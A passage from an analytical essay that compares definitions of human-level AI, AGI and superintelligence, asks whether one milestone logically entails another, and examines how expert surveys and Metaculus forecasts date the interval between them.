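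Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires a self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and other abilities that rise with it. If programming ability rose far enough and scientific reasoning rose with it, both would become vastly superhuman. Negotiating ability would rise too only if it was also connected to programming, or if superb programmers could build good negotiators. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities are connected to make the result interesting. That may be right, but a system that is superhuman at programming and science but can't negotiate is not HLMI, and might not be a superintelligence either.

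The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence people devise will be too human-centred. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about. This supports the importance of the conclusion, but doesn't show that one number can capture everything people care about. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, denies that general intelligence exists and says that abilities can conflict. Young children learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning. If machines face similar trade-offs, progress in one skill could hold back another, and a single machine might never reach human level in all of them.

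### Are humans a sensible yardstick?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that human intelligence is specialized. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people overlook how bad they are at everything else. Magnus Carlsen is a superb chess player by human standards, but it is not hard to write a program that plays much better. Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, because humans in general are bad at it.

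Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in a different sense, since it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Both sides could be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealized brain without those limits.

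*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly calls "human-level intelligence" a sociological comparison, because people vary so much and their abilities depend on what their surroundings have prepared them for. That variation is a good reason not to treat human level as proof of generality. It is a weaker objection to HLMI, which compares machines with workers one task at a time and doesn't assume that the workers are good at everything.

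Human specialization strengthens AI Impacts' argument. Suppose that on some objective scale people score 30 at chess and 80 at reading moods, and that a machine starts at zero and gains 10 points a year in both. It reaches human level at chess after three years and at reading moods after eight. By then its chess score is 80, far above the human 30. Machines would reach human level in everything at once only if they improved faster at the skills where people score higher, and by the right amount.

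### "Competitive with a human"

"Human-level" could instead describe a machine that is roughly as useful as a person overall, with some superhuman talents and some missing skills. AI Impacts calls this meaning "competitive with a human" and gives two reasons why people don't usually adopt it. The first is that it is hard to define meaningfully, because companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, and by that measure a microscope might count as superhuman. The second is that a machine worth as much as a person need not have the traits that make human-level AI important, such as agency, superior cognitive ability or a tendency to put people out of work.

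The choice makes a large difference to the dates. If "competitive" means an average score of 100, the machine with five skills reaches human level after a little over four years, when it scores about 190 in mathematics but only 54 in interior design. Superintelligence arrives five to fourteen years later, depending on what "greatly" means. Requiring human-level AI to have no weaknesses makes the two milestones nearly coincide.

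AI Impacts prefers the stricter meaning, but warns that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any machine meets that standard. For example, the machine with five skills could start replacing translators in year 4, six years before it can furnish a room as well as a person can.

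## Definitions written as an ordered series

Chalmers's three levels come in a guaranteed order because each is a threshold on a single number. Most definitions have several parts, and a series of them has a guaranteed order only if the parts line up. Let S be the higher definition in a pair and H the lower one. S entails H if all of these are true:

- S and H count the same tasks, and count them in the same way.
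- S requires at least as large a share of those tasks as H does.
- On every task, the standard that S sets with its baseline and margin is at least as high as the standard that H sets.
- H has no further condition, such as a price limit, that S lacks.

To prove this, take any AI that satisfies S. It meets S's standard on some set of tasks, and that set is at least as large as S requires. On each task in the set it also meets H's standard, because H's standard is no higher. The set is large enough for H, because H requires no larger a share of the same list. Any further condition in H is also in S, so the AI has already met it. The AI therefore satisfies H, and since it could have been any AI at all, there is no counterexample. If S requires a share s of the tasks and H a share h, the middle steps are:

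share of tasks at H's standard ≥ share of tasks at S's standard ≥ s ≥ h

The machine with terrible taste, the chess program rated 2200 and the $100,000 machine each exploited a gap in one of these conditions. Each pair below breaks only the condition on the left:

| Broken condition | Higher definition | Lower definition | Machine that meets only the higher one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tasks | Better than the best human at 9 of 10 office tasks | As good as a typical worker at 9 of 10 building-site tasks | A program with no body |
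| Coverage | Better than the best human at 8 of 10 office tasks | As good as a typical worker at 9 of 10 office tasks | One that excels at eight tasks and can't do the other two |
| Baseline | Better than a typical worker at 9 of 10 office tasks | As good as the best human at 9 of 10 office tasks | A good but unremarkable office worker |
| Margin | Slightly better than the best human at 9 of 10 office tasks | Far better than a typical worker at 9 of 10 office tasks | One that is slightly ahead at tasks everybody does about equally well |
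| No extra conditions | Better than the best human at 9 of 10 office tasks | As good as a typical worker at 9 of 10 office tasks, for under $50 an hour | A brilliant machine that costs $1,000 an hour |

The margin example is the easiest to overlook. The higher definition has a higher baseline but a smaller margin, and on a task like copying out an address, the best human is hardly better than a typical one.

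The conditions are enough to guarantee an order, but a pair can break a condition and still have one. For example, if S requires all ten office tasks and H requires any three of them, any system that meets S also meets H, even though the two lists differ.

In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), defines a series of two steps. AGI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence can go far beyond that. If superintelligence has to go far beyond human performance at every task, any superintelligence is also AGI. If it only has to do so overall, an AI that was far ahead of humans at almost everything but behind at one task would be superintelligent without being AGI.

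### Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI"

Researchers at Google DeepMind have written a longer series. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, rate AI systems by how well they perform and by whether they are narrow or general. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. To reach a level, it has to meet that level's standard on most tasks:

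1. Emerging AGI: "equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human"
2. Competent AGI: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults
3. Expert AGI: at least the 90th percentile
4. Exceptional AGI: at least the 99th percentile
5. Artificial superintelligence (ASI): "outperforms 100% of humans"

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

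If every level uses the same tasks and the same share of them, each level entails the one below it. An AI that outperforms everybody is above the 99th percentile of skilled adults, and therefore also above the 90th and the 50th. The step from Competent to Emerging AGI is less clear, because "somewhat better" could be read as an upper limit, and a master carpenter is much better than a person who has never held a saw. But Morris and colleagues describe their levels as minimums, and the median skilled adult is surely at least as good as an unskilled one.

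The share of tasks is a bigger problem, because Morris and colleagues don't fix it. They expect it to be very high but probably not 100 percent, and they leave open whether some tasks, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory at certain levels. If test designers settle these questions differently at different levels, a system could reach a higher level without reaching a lower one. For example, they might require superhuman performance on only 90 percent of tasks for ASI, because it is so hard to measure, but insist on 95 percent of tasks for Competent AGI. A system could then be ASI without being Competent AGI.

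The list of tasks must also stay the same at every level. A later framework from Google, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), proposes a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match, which could supply such a list. But Morris and colleagues also suggest that ASI might do things that no human can, such as communicating with animals. This would not affect the order if those tasks were optional, but it could if they counted towards the share of tasks required for ASI alone. Suppose the lower levels use 100 human tasks, ASI uses the same 100 plus 20 that no human can do, and every level requires success on 90 percent. An ASI could then fail 12 of its 120 tasks. If all 12 were human tasks, it would pass only 88 of the 100 and would not qualify even as Competent AGI.

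The order also holds only among general systems. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold as superhuman but narrow because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists, and this rating doesn't imply that it is a Competent AGI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports an objection by the researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who think generality comes in degrees. Their scheme, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several levels of generality, including one for agents that can operate across the majority of human cognitive domains.

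That seems more realistic, but it turns the series into a grid. One definition on the grid entails another only if it is at least as high on both ratings. "Superhuman in a third of all domains" and "competent in most domains" are each higher on one rating, so neither entails the other. If the first defined superintelligence and the second defined human-level AI, a superintelligent system would not necessarily count as human-level AI.

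Even the top level's definition omits "greatly", so the one-percent machine would be ASI on this scale but not a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition.

### The AI Futures Project's milestones

The AI Futures Project forecasts a series that begins with the automation of AI research and ends with general superintelligence. Some of its steps are logical and others are only expected:

| Milestone | What it requires | Does it entail the milestone in the row above? |
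|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Can replace the entire coding staff of a project to build AGI | |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Can fully automate AI research, with judgement equal to the top human researcher's | Yes, because it must also qualify as an Automated Coder |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceeds the project's top researcher by twice the gap between the top and the median researcher | Yes |
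| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | No, the order is only expected |
| Artificial Superintelligence (ASI) | Exceeds the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks | Yes in this short wording, but the detailed wording is less clear |

The first two milestones come in order by definition. An AI with superb judgement about which experiments to run might be a poor programmer, just as some human scientists are. The AI Futures Project includes the lower milestone in its definition of the higher one, so such an AI would not meet the higher milestone. Anyone can guarantee an order this way, however the skills are related.

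For the Superintelligent AI Researcher, the order follows from arithmetic. The AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of human researchers like those at the AI company, and measures how many standard deviations each one is above or below the median. Writing s for this number, the milestone is reached when

s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human))

If the top researcher is 3 standard deviations above the median, the AI must be 9 above the median. It must be better than both researchers as long as the top one is better than the median one. It has the same computing budget as the Superhuman AI Researcher and must also qualify as an Automated Coder, so it meets every condition for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

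The chain of entailment fails at TED-AI, which doesn't entail the Superintelligent AI Researcher because it only has to match the best people, not be far ahead of them. It doesn't entail the two easier milestones either. Under the detailed definition, a TED-AI could automate 95 percent of remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The programmers and researchers at one AI company are a tiny fraction of remote workers, so all of their jobs could be among the other 5 percent.

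The two definitions also allow different amounts of computing power. An Automated Coder must do its work with 5 percent of the project's supply, while a TED-AI may use up to half of all American computing power suitable for AI to do any tenth of the jobs. An AI could therefore pass the TED-AI test and still need far too much computing power to replace the project's programmers.

The expected order is reasonable because AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own work first. It would be surprising if AI could replace almost every remote worker except those who build AI. But the order is a forecast, and the AI Futures Project describes its method of getting from research ability to general ability as "very rough". In a later update, one of its forecasters accounts for unknown bottlenecks by giving each simulated future a 25 percent chance of requiring TED-AI to come at least six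 months after the Automated Coder, a delay that doesn't follow from the definitions of the two milestones.

The reverse entailment fails too. A Superintelligent AI Researcher could be very bad at negotiation or law, so it need not be a TED-AI. The definitions therefore allow either milestone to come first.

The definitions of ASI and TED-AI both cover virtually all cognitive tasks and compare the AI with the best humans, but ASI requires a higher margin. In the short wording, ASI therefore entails TED-AI, provided "virtually all" covers the same share of tasks in both. In the detailed wording, both must handle 95 percent of remote jobs, but only the TED-AI definition limits how much computing power the AI may use for a tenth of them. An ASI that has to do all its jobs at once with one company's resources presumably meets that limit easily, but one that can do them one at a time might need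 too much computing power for each to qualify as a TED-AI. Adding the limit to the definition of ASI would ensure that an ASI also meets this TED-AI requirement.

The wording of the lowest milestone has also changed. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts the Automated Coder milestone at the point where an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This compares whole workforces rather than performance on each task. An Automated Coder in this sense need not be human-level at every coding task, because a company might make that choice if its AI systems were worse than people at some kinds of programming but much faster at the rest. The guaranteed steps still hold as long as the higher milestones also refer to the new wording.

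### Definitions from different authors

Someone who writes a series of definitions can try to make them consistent with each other. Public debate about superintelligence mostly uses definitions from different organizations, and nobody has tried to make those consistent.

In October 2025 the *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". OpenAI defined superintelligence in a policy paper in April 2026. Goldman (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* that the term refers to AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans". The Decoder adds that the comparison is with people assisted by AI.

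The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines superintelligence by three requirements. The AI must work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and potentially be able to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. An AI also counts if someone could easily modify it to meet all three.

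A second bill would ban superintelligence altogether. Its sponsors introduced it on September 3, 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, counts an AI as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if people could easily modify it to do so. It also counts any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities.

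The table compares these with three definitions of human-level AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* requires an AI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and measures this with a score out of 100. Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

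| Superintelligence | AGI in OpenAI's charter | AGI in *A Definition of AGI* | HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Depends on reading: "economically valuable work" may include manual work, and "highly autonomous" is an extra condition | Does not: "essentially all" allows exceptions, a score of 100 percent does not | Does not: "more cheaply" |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Depends on reading: no tasks specified | Depends on reading: no tasks specified | Does not: "more cheaply" |
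| U.S. Senate bill, 2025 | Does not: "match or exceed" is less than "outperform" | Does not: "most domains or tasks" | Does not: "every task" |
| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Does not: "match or exceed" is less than "outperform" | Does not: "a broad range" | Does not: "every task" |

None of the twelve pairs is a clear entailment. HLMI gives the simplest results, because none of the definitions of superintelligence mentions price.

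The result for the *Statement on Superintelligence* and *A Definition of AGI* depends on taking the latter's test score literally. The test gives equal weight to ten areas of cognition and divides each into narrower abilities, including keeping a musical beat, which is worth one point out of 100. An AI that surpassed everyone alive at everything else but couldn't keep a beat would score 99 percent, and only 100 percent counts as AGI. Many people would call that a technicality and might say that such an AI has the versatility of a well-educated adult anyway.

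Larger gaps make less convincing counterexamples. For example, storing new long-term memories is worth ten points, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. But an AI that forgot everything it was told could hardly outperform all humans on *essentially all* cognitive tasks. So the entailment fails, but probably only for AIs that score very close to full marks. *A Definition of AGI* doesn't present the two milestones as a series. It lists Bostrom's superintelligence among several "strategically relevant" kinds of AI, and notes that some of these could arrive before or after AGI.

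OpenAI's charter is harder to assess because its wording is ambiguous. If "work" includes building houses and caring for patients, an AI that excels only at cognitive tasks might not outperform humans at most of it. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include robotics, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021, but that was three years after the charter and so is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant. An AI that answers any question very well but never acts unless asked might not be "highly autonomous" either. But if only cognitive work counts, and the cognitive tasks in the *Statement on Superintelligence* include running a long project without supervision, the entailment very probably holds.

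People also disagree about how high the charter's standard is. Morris and colleagues think it best matches their Exceptional level, the 99th percentile. Early in 2026, Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by Ajeya Cotra, described Dean Ball's claim that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had already met the charter's standard. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model couldn't run a vending machine at a profit.

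A small change in the wording of a superintelligence definition can also change a verdict. The Future of Life Institute, which launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, used a looser version in its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), where superintelligence is capable of "outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". An AI could meet this definition by outperforming all humans at 60 of 100 cognitive tasks while most paid work consisted of the other 40. The verdict for OpenAI's charter would then change from "depends on reading" to "does not", even if only cognitive work counted.

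Whether OpenAI's 2026 definition entails a human-level one also depends on how it is read, but for a different reason: it doesn't specify any tasks. It presumably means outperforming people at intellectual work in general. Even then, "the smartest humans" need not be the best humans at each task. A brilliant physicist, for example, may have no better sense of rhythm than the AI. Giving the humans AI assistance raises the baseline, which can only help an entailment. But the assistant must be weaker than the superintelligence, because people who could consult the superintelligence itself could submit its answers, and it could then outperform them only by being faster.

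The two bills set the bar for superintelligence so low that being a human-level AI can entail being a superintelligence, instead of the reverse. An AI that scores 100 percent on the test in *A Definition of AGI* matches a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, from reasoning to vision, which is surely a broad range. If "human" in Sanders and Casar's summary means a typical or even a well-educated person, any such AGI is a superintelligence. By the date rule, superintelligence in their sense would then arrive no later than this kind of AGI, and could arrive years earlier.

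The same is not true of the Senate bill, because an AI could get full marks on the test without being able to work alone for long stretches or modify itself. However, both bills count AI that someone could easily modify to qualify, so a model that lacked several human abilities could legally count as a superintelligence if a week of extra training would add them.

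## Survey questions about the time from human-level AI to superintelligence

The most often cited surveys ask when human-level AI will arrive, and then how likely superintelligence is within a certain time afterwards. A survey could instead find out which milestone researchers expect first by asking every respondent for a date for each.

### Müller and Bostrom's poll

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. They received 170 replies from the 549 people they asked, counting anyone in two groups once in each.

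After giving dates for HLMI, respondents had to assume that it would exist at some point. They then gave the chance that "within (2 years / 30 years) thereafter" there would be machine intelligence that greatly surpassed every human in most professions. The median answers were:

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
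| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The overall figure of 75 percent is due in large part to the people from the AGI conferences, who sent 42 percent of the replies. No other group had a median above 60 percent. According to the paper's abstract, experts expect superintelligence less than 30 years after HLMI, but the most-cited authors thought this only as likely as not. Individual answers to the 30-year question also varied widely, with a mean of 62 percent and a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

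People who thought the subject misguided may have been less likely to reply. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the first conference, refused to answer because he considered the questionnaire biased. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who hadn't replied and got three more answers. They compared the new answers with the earlier ones only on the date of HLMI, so the check doesn't show how sceptics would have answered the question about superintelligence.

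### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, each time with the wording in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. It asked them to "Assume that HLMI will exist at some point" and to say how likely it was that there would then be machine intelligence "vastly better than humans at all professions". An explanation in brackets gave the meaning of "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Respondents gave one probability for "Within two years of that point?" and another for "Within thirty years of that point?"

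| Survey | Respondents to whole survey | Answers to 30-year question | Median, 2 years | Median, 30 years | Year with 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 214 | 10% | 50% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 371 | 10% | 60% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 282 | 10% | 60% | 2047 |

The 2023 survey was by far the largest, but it produced fewer answers to this question than the previous survey. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each participant saw only one of three questions about a possible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly speeds up its own progress. Grace and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025, but the answers date from October 2023, so they don't reflect later developments in AI.

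Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the median answers about superintelligence after HLMI didn't change. Researchers may have moved both milestones earlier together, or they may fall back on round numbers when a question is this hard. Individual answers also varied considerably around the medians. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that the middle half of answers to the two-year question in 2016 ranged from 1 to 25 percent.

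The question format may have made the interval look longer than it would have under a different format. Both Müller and Bostrom's poll and the AI Impacts surveys gave respondents a number of years and asked for a probability. For HLMI itself, Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a probability and asked for a number of years. In 2023, the 50 percent point for HLMI was 34 years away among respondents given fixed years and 17 years away among those given fixed probabilities. Neither survey team used the second format for the interval. If it had the same effect there, researchers would give a much shorter wait when asked how many years after HLMI superintelligence would become 50 percent likely.

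### Better because cheaper

On a literal reading of the bracketed text in the AI Impacts question, a machine can become "vastly better" than humans just by getting cheaper. Suppose HLMI arrives as a machine that does every job one percent better than people, for one percent less money. Its abilities then stop improving, but its running costs fall a hundredfold over the following years. The machine then meets the question's definition because it is vastly cheaper than human workers in all professions, but by Bostrom's 2014 definition it is no closer to superintelligence than when it arrived.

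Prices could easily fall that far in the time allowed. Another question in the 2016 AI Impacts questionnaire stated that computing hardware had become 20 times cheaper over the previous ten years. At that rate, hardware would become less than twice as cheap in two years, but 8,000 times cheaper in thirty. A participant who expected the trend to continue, and who thought computing would be the main cost of machine labour, should have given a probability close to 100 percent for thirty years, but the median answer was 50 percent. If AI prices instead fell tenfold each year, the top of Gundlach and colleagues' range, the machine would be a hundred times cheaper after two years, and even the two-year answer should be high.

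It seems more likely that most participants paid little attention to the bracket than that they expected the trend to end or were thinking of robots, which need motors and metal as well as chips. In a companion question, participants estimated the chance that machine intelligence would dramatically speed up technological improvement, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of HLMI. The median answer was 80 percent in all three surveys. Few people who expected such a speed-up would also give a 40 or 50 percent chance that machines would still be neither vastly more capable nor vastly cheaper than people.

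The published reports also give little attention to the bracket. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* describes the question as about AI that performs "vastly better than humans in all tasks", and Grace and colleagues also leave out the price. A reader of either paper would assume the medians concern ability.

The bracket affects the order of the milestones as well as the time between them. One might expect "vastly better than humans at all professions" to entail HLMI, since HLMI only has to be better and cheaper by any amount. With "or" in the bracket, it doesn't:

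- The $100,000 machine qualifies as vastly better but is too expensive to be HLMI.
- A machine that does every job exactly as well as people, for a hundredth of the price, qualifies as vastly cheaper. It is not HLMI either, because HLMI has to do the work better.

In both cases the supposed second milestone could arrive years before the first. Changing "or" to "and" would remove both counterexamples.

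### What "thereafter" takes for granted

The word "thereafter" leads respondents to imagine HLMI arriving first. Suppose a respondent instead expects superintelligence in 2040 and HLMI in 2050. Superintelligent machines would then have existed for a decade when HLMI arrived. Unless something destroys them, the literal answer is close to 100 percent, both for the two years after HLMI and for the question's other period.

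Someone who expects HLMI in 2050 and superintelligence six months later would give the same two answers. Readers of the results would conclude that both people expect a fast take-off, meaning rapid progress from human level to superintelligence. Müller and Bostrom interpret their results in this way when they write that experts give "a low probability for a fast takeoff". But the first person might think that progress is slow, and that machines will take ten years after becoming superintelligent to master the last few human skills.

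The same belief about the order could also lead that person to answer 0 percent. "There will be" can mean "there will exist" or "there will appear", and on the second reading nothing new appears after 2050. The AI Impacts wording allows another reading, because "within two years of that point" can include the two years before it, just as a battle in 1913 took place within two years of the outbreak of war in 1914.

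Most people are not certain of the order, and their answers combine two different probabilities. Here are two invented respondents, who both take "there will be" to mean "there will exist":

| | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence comes before HLMI | 50% | 5% |
| It comes within 2 years after HLMI | 5% | 50% |
| It comes 2 to 30 years after HLMI | 25% | 25% |
| It comes later still, or never | 20% | 20% |
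| **Answer for 2 years** | 55% | 55% |
| **Answer for 30 years** | 80% | 80% |

Dora thinks superintelligence may well come first, Emil thinks this very unlikely, and the survey can't tell them apart.

The answers do contain some information about the order. On this reading, the two-year answer is the probability that superintelligence comes first plus the probability that it follows within two years:

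two-year answer = P(superintelligence first) + P(superintelligence within 2 years after HLMI)

A respondent's probability that superintelligence comes first can't be larger than their total answer. At least half of the respondents in each AI Impacts survey answered 10 percent or less, so they can have given superintelligence at most a 10 percent chance of coming first. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the mean answer for two years was 19 percent, so the average probability that superintelligence comes first was at most 19 percent.

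This is weak evidence that researchers expect HLMI first, because the wording gave them no reason to consider the alternative. Someone who had never thought about the order would probably treat the question as one about how quickly AI goes from human level to superintelligence, and the 10 percent would then be a guess about that speed.

Both questions also tell respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, which excludes every future in which superintelligence arrives but HLMI never does. A respondent might think there is a 20 percent chance that machines will far surpass people in nearly everything while people always remain better at some task. That future is the clearest case of superintelligence without human-level AI, but the probability the respondent gives it has no effect on their answer.

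Adding the interval to the date for HLMI gives a date for superintelligence, but it always puts superintelligence second, whatever the respondents believed. Müller and Bostrom summarize their results in a similar way, with AI reaching human ability by 2040–50 and superintelligence following 2 to 30 years later. Survey designers could avoid assuming this order by adding the option "superintelligence will already exist" or by asking each person for both dates.

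### When the clock starts

The length of the interval also depends on where it begins, and AI Impacts' definition of HLMI sets a more demanding starting point than Müller and Bostrom's. AI Impacts changed the definition partly because it feared that people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance.

Suppose a forecaster is certain that AI will develop like this:

| Year | What happens | Milestone |
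|---|---|---|
| 2035 | A machine does most professions as well as a typical human | HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's poll |
| 2044 | A machine greatly surpasses every human in most professions | Superintelligence in Müller and Bostrom's poll |
| 2050 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys |
| 2051 | A machine is vastly more capable than people in all professions | "Vastly better" in the AI Impacts surveys |

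In Müller and Bostrom's poll, this forecaster would expect a nine-year interval and answer 0 percent for within two years and 100 percent for within thirty. In an AI Impacts survey, the interval would be one year and both answers would be 100 percent. The forecaster would seem to have switched from expecting a slow take-off to expecting a fast one, even though their beliefs about the future had not changed. If a survey combined the AI Impacts definition of HLMI with Müller and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, the forecaster would expect superintelligence six years before HLMI.

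The real surveys suggest that the starting point could have moved by many years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. AI Impacts reports a median of 2057 for the most similar question in its 2016 survey. If the new definition accounted for the whole difference, the 30-year period would start 17 years later, a shift of more than half its length. The new definition probably accounts for only part of the difference, since AI Impacts asked different people several years later.

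Other things equal, a later start should make the interval shorter and the probabilities higher. Yet the 30-year medians in the AI Impacts surveys are lower than Müller and Bostrom's, at 50 to 60 percent compared with 75 percent. One possible reason is that the definition of superintelligence also became stricter, changing from "most professions" to "all professions". Another is that the AI Impacts surveys didn't recruit from AGI conferences. The 100 most-cited authors in the earlier poll gave medians of 5 and 50 percent, close to the 10 and 50 percent of 2016. Separating the effect of the definitions from that of the respondents would require asking the same group both questions.

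AI Impacts also cautions that much of the data from a 2019 survey by other researchers is not directly comparable, because those researchers reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI. The three AI Impacts surveys are much easier to compare with each other. The main difference is that the 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, and Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the added venues held similar opinions.

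Even within the AI Impacts surveys, the interval starts with a definition about tasks and ends with one about professions. This difference may matter, because researchers in the same surveys dated the automation of all occupations decades later than HLMI. If people answering the interval question thought of professions in the same way, their estimates included time for AI to become able to do every profession at all. The medians would then be a poor measure of how long AI takes to go from slightly better than people to vastly better.

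### A poll with no question about human-level AI

Oren Etzioni's 2016 poll avoided the problem of the interval by asking only when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's 1998 definition. According to AI Impacts, 80 of the 193 fellows who received the question replied:

| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
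| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

These fellows' answers don't show that they thought human-level AI was a long way off too. Three fellows who all expected superintelligence in 2060 would have chosen "in more than 25 years", even if they expected human-level AI at very different times. The first might have expected it in 2025, the second in 2058, and the third in 2080, thinking that machines would take that long to match a few human skills. A fellow who chose "never" could have expected human-level AI the following year, while believing that machines would never get far beyond it.

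If superintelligence entails human-level AI, then by the date rule human-level AI is at least as probable as superintelligence by any given year. This limits how late the date of human-level AI can be, but not how early. Someone who gave superintelligence a 5 percent chance by 2041 would have to give human-level AI at least 5 percent by then, but could give it 95 percent without contradiction.

An early date for superintelligence is more informative. If the entailment holds, the six fellows who expected superintelligence within 10 to 25 years were also committed to human-level AI by 2041. Otherwise, they could have expected human-level AI later, or never. The entailment certainly fails for HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, because that definition includes a cost requirement and the one in Etzioni's question does not mention cost.

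AI Impacts ran its first survey only a few months after Etzioni's. Its respondents gave HLMI a 10 percent chance within nine years, whereas none of Etzioni's fellows expected superintelligence within ten. The two results could easily reflect the same opinion. For example, a fellow could have expected human-level AI around 2040 and superintelligence twenty years later. Etzioni didn't ask how long it would take to get from one to the other, so the fellows' answers can't be converted into dates for human-level AI.

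## Forecasts that date superintelligence before human-level AI

Forecasts on the site Metaculus imply that superintelligence will arrive before human-level AI. In the second half of 2026, the median forecast for the first "weakly general" AI was 3 September 2027, and the median forecast for the time from then to the first superintelligent AI was 28.1 months. Adding the two medians gives January 2030 for superintelligence. The median forecast for the first "general AI", the site's version of human-level AI, was ten months later, on 8 November 2030.

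The dates have been in this order for years. In December 2023 the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about AI, noticed that superintelligence came out about four years before AGI. The gap has since shrunk, grown and shrunk again:

| When | Weak AGI | Wait for superintelligence | Implied date of superintelligence | General AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | October 2026 | 2 years | October 2028 | August 2032 | 3 years 10 months |
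| Late 2024 | October 2027 | 42.2 months | April 2031 | January 2032 | 9 months |
| October 2025 | September 2027 | 32.6 months | June 2030 | June 2033 | 3 years |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | 28.1 months | January 2030 | November 2030 | 10 months |

A user called casens (2021) wrote the question about the wait, whose title begins *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*. The late-2024 row combines November forecasts from that question's page with a December forecast for general AI on Metaculus. The gap then widened, mostly because Metaculus forecasters moved their date for general AI later, to June 2033. It may now be closing, since by mid-November 2026 or soon after, the median in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* had moved earlier, to 15 April 2030. If the other two forecasts stayed where they were,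 superintelligence is now forecast only three months before general AI.

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar mismatch. The forecasts at the time implied 57 months between weak AGI and general AI, but only about 26 between weak AGI and superintelligence. Metaculus's definition of superintelligence is far more demanding than its definition of general AI, although the post treats them as the same milestone, and this difference makes the mismatch harder to explain. Another forum user was puzzled that general AI was forecast for 2038, eleven years after weak AGI, when superintelligence was forecast to follow weak AGI by about ten months.

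### What counts as superintelligence on Metaculus

Robotics looks like the obvious explanation for forecasts that date superintelligence before human-level AI. Metaculus's definition of general AI requires the system to control a robot, and one might think that a superintelligence wouldn't have to.

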